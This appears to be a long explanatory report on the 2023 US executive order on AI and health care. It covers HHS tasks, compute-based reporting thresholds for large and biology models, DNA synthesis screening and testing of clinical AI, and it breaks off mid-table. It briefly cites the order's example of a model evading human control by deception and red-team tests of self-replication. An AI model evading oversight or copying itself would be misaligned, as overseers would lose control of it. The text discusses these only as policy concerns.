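# The 2023 US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Health Care

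## What the order was and what it could require

Executive Order 14110 was a set of presidential instructions to US federal agencies on how to develop, buy, use and oversee artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, so it was in force for a little under fifteen months. The order, titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), a report by Congress's research staff, counts more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 federal bodies.

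Health care took up a modest share of the order. Section 8, on consumers, patients, passengers and students, sets nine tasks with due dates and assigns five to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the cabinet department that runs the large public health insurance programmes, regulates medicines and medical devices, and funds medical research. The order includes two more provisions for HHS elsewhere, one on public benefits and one on grants.

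Biden acted by executive order because Congress had passed no general law on AI. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, attributed this to Congress's inability to agree on legislation and noted that the work would fall to understaffed agencies. A president can reorganize work inside the government by order, but needs authority from an existing statute to impose a duty on a hospital or software firm.

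### The eight principles and the definition of AI

Section 2 sets out eight principles, under which agencies were to keep AI safe and secure, promote responsible innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy and civil liberties, manage the government's own use of AI, and lead internationally. Two of them name health care. Under civil rights, Biden listed it with hiring and housing as areas where AI had deepened discrimination. Under consumer protection, it comes first among the "critical fields" where a mistake could do serious harm. Officials were to follow the principles, so far as existing law allowed, when carrying out the tasks in the rest of the order, but the principles added no tasks of their own.

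Biden's order took its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which describes a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. The system takes in data from machines and people, turns the data into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action. Legal commentary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes to clients, pointed out that this definition covers much more than chatbots like ChatGPT.

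That breadth mattered in health care, where much of the AI in use in 2023 made predictions and did not write text. A program that uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of a return to hospital within 30 days easily fits the definition. A fixed rule typed in by a nurse or programmer (raise a flag if the temperature is above 38°C and the pulse above 90) is harder to place. It makes a recommendation, so it fits the definition's first sentence, but it arguably fails the second because nothing in it came from automated analysis. The order does not settle such cases, but this mattered little because no private duty in the health provisions depended on the definition.

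### Statutes, rules, guidance and orders

Federal law usually reaches a private hospital in two steps. Congress passes a statute, which binds the people and organisations it covers. The statute often leaves details to an agency, which fills them in by rule. To make a rule, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final text. This procedure, called notice and comment, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A valid rule has the force of law, and a firm that breaks it can face the penalties the statute provides.

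Guidance is weaker than a statute or a rule. *Good guidance practices* (2019), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance document as one that describes the agency's interpretation of, or policy on, a regulatory issue. The FDA calls such documents its "current thinking" and states that they bind neither the agency nor the public. A firm may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and the rules. Many firms follow guidance anyway because the agency that wrote it will also review their product.

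An executive order is a directive from the president to the officials who work under him. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), it has legal effect only if the president is using a power from Article II of the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated. Article II makes the president head of the executive branch and charges him with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. He can therefore tell the Secretary of HHS to set up a task force or write a plan, provided the work is within the department's legal powers and budget. Article II does not give him a general power to tell a private hospital how to run its software.

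An executive order needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, as two earlier orders illustrate. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman that power. Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump ordered the Secretary of Agriculture to take action to keep meat and poultry processors operating. He cited a statute, the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private production for national defence.

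Courts still use the scheme from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. An order commanding every hospital to test its AI would probably have fallen into the middle category at best. In section 4.2, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of the largest models. He invoked no comparable authority in the health provisions, which direct only the Secretary of HHS to act.

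Biden could not have rewritten HHS rules himself. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) explains that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Supreme Court held in 1992, so his own acts need no notice and comment. But an agency that makes, amends or repeals a rule at his direction must generally still follow that procedure. A president can change rules by order alone where a statute gives him the rulemaking power personally, as Trump did in July 2018 with the civil service rules on hiring administrative law judges. The statutes on medical devices and health record software give that power to the Secretary of HHS. A president who wants a new duty for health AI therefore has to have HHS propose a rule, wait for comments, and then defend the final text in court as something the statute allows.

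Section 13 of the order contains the usual limits. Agencies had to act consistently with existing law and within the money Congress had appropriated, and the order created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government. If HHS missed a deadline, a patients' group could not sue under the order to make it comply, and enforcement was left to the White House.

### The agencies inside HHS

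HHS does most of its work through component agencies, and each draws its powers from particular statutes. Six of them matter for health AI:

- The FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and its later amendments.
- The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software under the HITECH Act of 2009 and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.
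- The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces nondiscrimination law, chiefly section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and the health privacy rules under the HIPAA statute of 1996.
- The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) run the federal health insurance programmes under the Social Security Act.
- The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) studies the safety of care and, under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, lists the organisations to which hospitals can report errors in confidence.
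- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and conduct medical research under the Public Health Service Act of 1944.

None of these statutes is specifically about AI, so each agency has authority over an AI tool only through something the agency already regulates or pays for: a device, a certified record system, a provider that takes federal money, an insurance claim, or a research grant.

### The health tasks

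The table lists the seven provisions addressed to the Secretary of HHS, with their operative words. Harris and Jaikaran calculated the calendar dates from the day counts in the order.

| Section | Addressee | Operative words | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8(b)(i) | Secretary of HHS, consulting Defense and Veterans Affairs | "shall … establish" | An HHS AI Task Force, which then had to develop a strategic plan for responsible use of AI in health and human services | Task force by 28 January 2024; plan within 365 days of its creation |
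| 8(b)(ii) | Secretary of HHS, consulting relevant agencies | "shall direct HHS components, as the Secretary of HHS deems appropriate" | A strategy to determine whether health AI keeps up appropriate quality, including a policy on AI assurance (evaluating tools before and during use) | 27 April 2024 |
| 8(b)(iii) | Secretary of HHS, consulting relevant agencies | "shall … consider appropriate actions" | Helping providers that take federal money to understand and obey nondiscrimination law as it relates to AI | 27 April 2024 |
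| 8(b)(iv) | Secretary of HHS, consulting Defense and Veterans Affairs | "shall … establish" | An AI safety programme, with voluntary Patient Safety Organizations, to identify and record clinical errors from AI | 29 October 2024 |
| 8(b)(v) | Secretary of HHS | "shall develop" | A strategy for regulating AI in drug development | 29 October 2024 |
| 7.2(b)(i) | Secretary of HHS, consulting relevant agencies | "shall … publish" | A plan on automated systems that states and localities use to run HHS benefits | 27 April 2024 |
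| 5.2(e) | Secretary of HHS | "shall identify and, as appropriate … prioritize" | Grants and other awards for responsible health AI | None |

HHS released the plan required under section 8(b)(i) on 10 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025). If HHS had taken the full 90 days to create the task force, the plan would not have been due until 27 January, a week after the order was revoked.

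Section 5.2(e) has no deadline, but it was the provision most likely to affect outside organisations early, because an agency can attach terms to its funding. Biden named three uses for the awards: tools that build personalised immune-response profiles, better health data (through ONC's 2024 Leading Edge Acceleration Projects), and an NIH programme called AIM-AHEAD that works on health equity and the diversity of researchers. The law firm Hogan Lovells told clients that organisations with government-funded projects would be among the first affected and should prepare to build agency standards into their research. Heather Ross, who teaches nursing and health innovation at Arizona State University, told GovCIO Media & Research in *AI Executive Order Directs Health Agencies to Address Safety Concerns* that the order could draw attention to AI by marking it as a federal priority and could direct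 federal resources to the work.

### How much turned on the verbs

"Shall establish" is the firmest wording in the table. After 29 October 2024, an outsider could check whether HHS had set up an AI safety programme. But this requirement bound only the department. The programme was to work with voluntary bodies and produce "informal guidelines", so a hospital that never reported an AI error would not violate the order.

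The provision on discrimination uses the phrase "shall consider appropriate actions", which requires much less. A Secretary who held meetings, weighed the options and did nothing more could fairly claim to have complied. The provision lists some possible actions, such as technical assistance to providers and guidance in response to complaints, but introduces them with "may include".

Section 8(b)(ii) required the Secretary to direct somebody to develop a quality strategy, and the work had to include an assurance policy. The Secretary could decide which parts of HHS would do the work and much of the range of topics. Read literally, the 180-day deadline applies to giving the direction, so the strategy itself has no due date, although Harris and Jaikaran reasonably list it under 27 April 2024.

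Biden left independent regulatory agencies out of the order's definition of "agency", and section 8(a) only "encouraged" them to consider using their powers to protect consumers from AI harms. These agencies include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, including those of health apps. Congress had barred presidents from dismissing the heads of several such agencies at will, and a 1935 Supreme Court precedent upheld that protection. The court overturned the precedent in June 2026 by six votes to three, as NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The case was about firing and did not directly decide what a president may order a commissioner to do, but a president who can dismiss commissioners has less reason to limit himself to encouragement.

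Biden did not tell HHS to propose a rule in any of the seven health provisions. The closest he came was in section 8(b)(i), where the strategic plan was to contain policies and frameworks, "possibly including regulatory action, as appropriate". By contrast, in section 4.2(c) he told the Secretary of Commerce to "propose regulations" within 90 days on foreign customers of American cloud computing firms. In section 7.2(b)(ii) he told the Secretary of Agriculture to issue guidance to the state and local offices that run food and other benefits, covering among other things when an applicant can appeal to a human reviewer. The matching task for HHS, one paragraph earlier in the order, was to publish a plan.

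### What already governed health AI in October 2023

Existing law already covered some uses of AI in health care when Biden signed the order. The FDA had long reviewed software that counts as a medical device. Congress had taken some decision-support software out of the device definition in December 2016, and in September 2022 the FDA issued guidance on which software it still considered a device. The HIPAA privacy rules applied to patient data whether or not an algorithm used it. In April 2023 CMS issued a final rule limiting how private Medicare plans may decide what to cover, including plans that relied on algorithms.

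Two other rules were already in draft. On 4 August 2022, HHS had proposed a nondiscrimination rule with a provision on clinical algorithms, and on 18 April 2023, ONC had proposed disclosure requirements for predictive tools in certified health record software. In its note on the order, Hogan Lovells reminded clients of these proposals and warned that the government could act before the new standards were in place.

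The United States lacked a single set of requirements for AI in health care, and still lacked one in December 2025, when the Congressional Research Service wrote that there were no comprehensive federal standards.

### A sepsis alert on 31 October 2023

A firm might sell hospitals a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can shut down organs within hours. The program reads pulse, temperature and laboratory results from the electronic record, estimates the risk with a model fitted to past patients, and alerts a nurse when the risk passes a set level. It clearly meets the order's definition of AI. Yet on 31 October 2023, the day after the signing, the order placed no new duty on the firm or its hospital customers. All the health tasks belonged to HHS, most were not due for months, and a model of this kind would be far too small to fall under the reporting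 requirement in section 4.2.

A firm whose software detects sepsis may well have had legal obligations before the order. FDA guidance from September 2022 gave software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and raises an alarm, as an example of a medical device. On that reading, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required the firm to meet the device requirements both before and after the order.

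A new duty on the firm's customers could affect the firm indirectly. OCR could finalise the nondiscrimination rule, and did so in the spring of 2024. The rule binds hospitals that take federal money, and a hospital that must look for bias in its tools will question the company that sold them.

Certification was another, less direct way to regulate health care AI. In 2009, Congress gave HHS the power to set certification criteria for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so a company that wants to sell to them can hardly do without it. ONC finalised its April 2023 proposal that December, and from the start of 2025 developers of certified software had to make information about the design and testing of predictive tools available to users. The rule applied directly to a record software company that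 sold its own sepsis alert. It would have affected an independent firm whose alert ran inside another company's record system indirectly, through a request for information or a contract clause.

Trump's revocation of the order left ONC's disclosure requirement for AI tools in place, because ONC had imposed it by rule and needed another rule to remove it. ONC published a proposal in December 2025 and finalised a scaled-back version in October 2026, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The final version drops the disclosure requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was scheduled for publication on 28 October and generally takes effect 60 days after publication, though some amendments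 are delayed until 1 January 2027.

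## Which AI models had to be reported and tested

Section 4.2 required companies to report if they were building, or planned to build, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large, broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Biology models, which researchers use to design proteins and drugs, were much closer to being covered than clinical software was, because Biden set a lower computing threshold for models trained on genetic and protein sequences.

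### The definition

A foundation model is one that a developer trains on a large body of data so that other people can adapt it to many uses. "Dual-use" is a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. Section 3(k) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, joins the two ideas in a definition with five elements:

- The developer trained the model on broad data.
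- The model generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word, and people do not have to label examples for it.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or national public health or safety.

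Biden gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically, on a scale that makes powerful cyberattacks possible. Or it might evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

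The last element most clearly separates these models from medical AI. A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose may do serious harm, but "national public health" suggests dangers on the scale of an epidemic. The parameter count is the vaguest element. A model with 30 billion parameters clearly has "tens of billions" and one with 7 billion does not, but lawyers could dispute whether 12 billion is enough.

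### What went into a report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers had to describe:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who copies them can run), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or cause harm, and what the company had done about the results.

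The red-team tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to send the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

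The interim wording covered tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests on biological weapons had no results to send. Section 4.2 set no pass mark and gave Commerce no power to stop a model's release, even if the reported results were alarming. None of the four subjects concerned whether a model gives sound medical advice, and the order left the testing of clinical tools to HHS.

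### The Defense Production Act

Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", when he considers this necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey defence-related industries.

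BIS set out its reasons in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Makers of aircraft, signals equipment and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which American companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. BIS added that hostile states or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and that the government might have to invest in defences.

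The link to industrial capacity is weakest in that last reason. Asking how many companies can build advanced models is like asking how many shipyards can build destroyers, but collecting safety test results every quarter, indefinitely, looks more like supervising a product. Congress had passed no law for supervising advanced AI models. However, the statute is broadly worded, leaves much to the president's discretion, and includes homeland security in its definition of national defence. The government had a reasonable case for demanding information, but its case would have been much weaker if it had used the same provision to require tests or forbid a release. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

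### The compute thresholds

A developer cannot know before training whether a model will be able to help someone make a weapon. Biden therefore set interim thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They applied until Commerce set its own technical conditions:

- more than 10²⁶ operations for any model;
- more than 10²³ operations for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, a line a thousand times lower.

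Biological sequence data means the order of the bases in DNA or RNA, or of the amino acids in a protein. Doctors' notes, laboratory results and X-ray images are not sequences, so even a model trained on the records of every patient in the country would have fallen under the higher threshold. The order did not define "primarily", so it was unclear which threshold applied to a model trained half on DNA and half on scientific text.

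A separate threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard for AI training in 2023. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Real training runs often achieve about 40 per cent of the maximum speed, so they would take about a month.

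A cluster of 1,000 such chips would fall far below the hardware threshold. Running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, it could still train a biology model using more than 10²³ operations in about three days. The lower threshold for biology models therefore covered work that a well-funded research institute could do.

### How to estimate a model's compute

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

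compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of training data, such as a piece of a word, a DNA base or an amino acid. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of six. BIS's proposal also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

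Training a general model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the general threshold. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross the threshold.

Suppose a hospital then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a billion tokens of clinical text. This adds about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or one part in 15,000 of the original total. Training a sepsis predictor, even a large one with 10 million parameters and a billion data points, takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a billionth of the reporting threshold.

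Training a protein model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, however, takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the biological threshold. Real models have used more. The American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, which generates new proteins, in June 2024 and reported that training its largest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, announced Evo 2, a DNA model in two sizes, in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

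| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Threshold | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | No |
| Fine-tuning it on clinical text | 70 billion | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ (added) | 10²⁶ | No |
| Sepsis predictor | 10 million | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁶ | No |
| Protein model | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Yes |
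| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | Yes |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | Yes |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Borderline |

### Small biology models over the line

The smaller Evo 2 model's training compute was almost exactly at the biological threshold, but the model has far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. It is unclear whether the Arc Institute would have had to report the model if it had finished it a few months earlier and trained it slightly longer.

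A lawyer could argue that the reporting duty does not apply. Section 4.2(a) covers "potential dual-use foundation models", and a model with 7 billion parameters is too small to meet the definition in section 3(k). The lawyer could add that DNA is hardly "broad data" and that genetics is not "a wide range of contexts". Those two points would also help EvolutionaryScale, even though its ESM3 model has 98 billion parameters.

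Section 4.2(b) supports a duty to report biology models above the lower computing threshold, even those that did not meet the full definition of a dual-use foundation model. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require compliance for "any model" above the threshold until the department set its own conditions. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the lower threshold would have covered almost no models and Biden would have had little reason to include it. But the reports themselves were to be about dual-use foundation models, so the text does not settle the point, and a cautious developer would have reported.

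### Commerce's proposed rule

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a permanent system. Each quarter, a developer would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects in the order, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to add.

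BIS raised the networking speed in the interim cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It defined "company" broadly, to include universities and research centres. It also counted fine-tuning as training, but only a single run above 10²⁶ operations triggered reporting, so a hospital that adapted someone else's very large model would have had nothing to report. Biden's interim wording covered any model "trained using" that much compute, so it might have included the hospital's version.

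The proposal left biology models to a separate survey, so the question about small ones remained open. BIS expected the general thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and estimated their combined paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. It wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order three months later, removing the instruction the proposal was based on. BIS keeps survey answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned from the one round of reporting that took place.

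### What NIST produced

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on developing and testing AI. NIST met the deadline by publishing its Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, as a supplement to the voluntary risk framework it had published the year before. The profile describes 12 risks of models that produce text, images or other content, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, and confabulation, which is NIST's word for confident false output. As an example of confabulation, the profile describes a made-up summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Hospitals can use the profile as a checklist, but following it is voluntary.

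NIST was slower to produce guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models. Its AI Safety Institute published a draft in July 2024 on how to anticipate and measure misuse, protect model weights from theft and decide whether a model is safe to release. It published a second draft in January 2025, days before the order was revoked. The red-team standards that were meant to shape the companies' reports were never finalized while the order was in force.

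### Whether compute measures danger

Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in the harm they could do. Arc excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's training data to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. Including them would not have changed the compute estimate if the total number of tokens had stayed the same. Better training methods let developers get more from each operation, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold get stronger every year. Fine-tuning can also give a model new skills with a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it.

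Compute still has practical advantages. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts from facts it already has, and would find it hard to hide a run that occupies a giant data centre for weeks. Biden used the number only to decide who must send information, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only had some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold was the more serious mistake. The order partly allowed for that by setting a lower threshold for biology and instructing Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Compute was defensible as a first filter, but it could not have served as a safety test.

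Commerce used a compute threshold again in January 2025, in a rule that restricted exports of model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the threshold as a proxy for capability, like the one in the order. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, Commerce added exceptions for models whose weights anyone could download and for closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones, even if the closed models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A California law signed in September 2025 also used the 10²⁶ threshold to define the frontier models whose developers must publish safety information.

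### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A computer can design a dangerous virus or toxin, but somebody still has to make it. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and some make it themselves on benchtop machines. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. In section 4.4 of the order, Biden dealt with AI and biological weapons largely through such screening. He also commissioned a government assessment of the threat and a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

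Screening of synthetic DNA orders had been voluntary. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make it a condition of funding. OSTP released the framework on 29 April 2024, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. Researchers with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. This applied to medical research too, because the NIH is one of the largest funders of life-science research.

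Once agencies had adopted the funding condition, it no longer depended wholly on the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points to documents from the NIH and the Department of Energy that put the framework into their own terms. The larger disruption came on 5 May 2025, when Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that he directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework. Researchers then waited 18 months for the replacement.

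The White House released a new national policy on 5 November 2026. It requires everyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers that verify both the customer and the sequence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). This is stricter than Biden's approach, which would have accepted a supplier's own statement that it complied. NIST, which already had a programme called *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, must write the standards and tests. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, reports that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from October 2027.

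The policy has two large gaps. The first is that it binds only people who take federal money. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges Congress to cover the remaining buyers. Such a law may be possible, since Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for mandatory screening in both parties and in the industry. The second gap is technical, because suppliers need to check only sequences of at least 50 base pairs. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that someone could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them. A sequence newly designed with AI may also be dangerous without resembling anything on a supplier's list, and the Congressional Research Service cites NIST's view that current tools could miss such designs.

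### What frontier developers are asked to do now

In June 2026, Trump issued *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which replaces the compute threshold with a test of ability. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyberattack and cyberdefence skills to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it gives no authority for compulsory licensing.

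This test measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but the threshold is secret, so developers cannot check it themselves. The test also covers only cyber skills, so it excludes even a highly capable biology model that would have crossed Biden's lower threshold. Health care appears in the order mainly as a target that needs protection. Under the order, federal officials should help rural hospitals, among other organizations, obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

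Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the voluntary arrangement at a White House meeting in August. The government did not publish the arrangement, and in September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

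- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord asks for more than section 4.2, which sought only the results of whatever tests a company had run. It calls for continuous monitoring and an outside check. But its reports go to the company's own board, and it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and notes a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

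The Accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. SpaceX is now listed among the six in place of xAI. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

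Neither EvolutionaryScale nor the Arc Institute signed the Accord. The DNA screening policy applies to suppliers and their customers. A separate federal policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an entity such as a country of concern. An American developer who uses more than 10²³ operations to train a protein model today therefore has no general federal duty to report it.

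## Testing health AI before and after use, and recording its errors

Biden left the question of how well large models performed in medicine to HHS; his reporting requirement for those models did not cover it. In section 8(b), he asked HHS for an assurance policy on testing health AI before and during use, and for a programme to record errors that the testing missed.

### What "quality" meant in the order

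Section 8(b)(ii), as printed in the Federal Register, called for a strategy to determine whether health AI maintained "appropriate levels of quality". HHS had to write an assurance policy and work out what infrastructure it would need for "pre-market assessment" and "post-market oversight" of algorithms against real-world data.

These phrases come from medical device regulation, where a product usually enters the market on a clear date. Much hospital software has no such date. A hospital may build a model from its own records and never sell it, or a vendor may switch on a new model inside a record system the hospital bought years ago. Biden did not say what level of quality was appropriate or who should measure it.

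Section 8(b)(i) of the order created the HHS AI Task Force. The task force's strategic plan had to cover the long-term safety of AI tools, significant modifications to them and their performance in different population groups. It also had to cover documentation to help users judge whether a tool was safe in their own setting.

### Held-out data, new hospitals and drift

A developer usually starts with the records of past patients, fits a model to most of them and sets the rest aside. Checking the model's predictions on these held-out patients shows whether it has merely memorised quirks of the training data. But the held-out patients were treated on the same wards, by the same doctors, with blood tests from the same laboratory, so good results on them are weak evidence of how well the model will work at any other hospital.

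External validation means running the finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with medicine. For example, if doctors at the training hospital order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, the model may learn to treat the order as a sign of sepsis. At a hospital that orders the test for nearly everyone in the emergency department, the order is almost useless for predicting sepsis.

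A model that passes testing can still get worse later, which statisticians call drift. This can happen when the mix of patients changes, the laboratory replaces a machine, or doctors adopt a new treatment guideline. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because Covid-19 had changed its patients so much that the model was raising false alarms.

To notice drift, a hospital has to keep comparing the tool's predictions with patients' outcomes while staff are using it, but acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a correct alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

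### Why the same alert can be right half the time or rarely

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test picks out. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Take an alert with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and run it on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

| | Hospital where 10% have the condition | Hospital where 2% have it |
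|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
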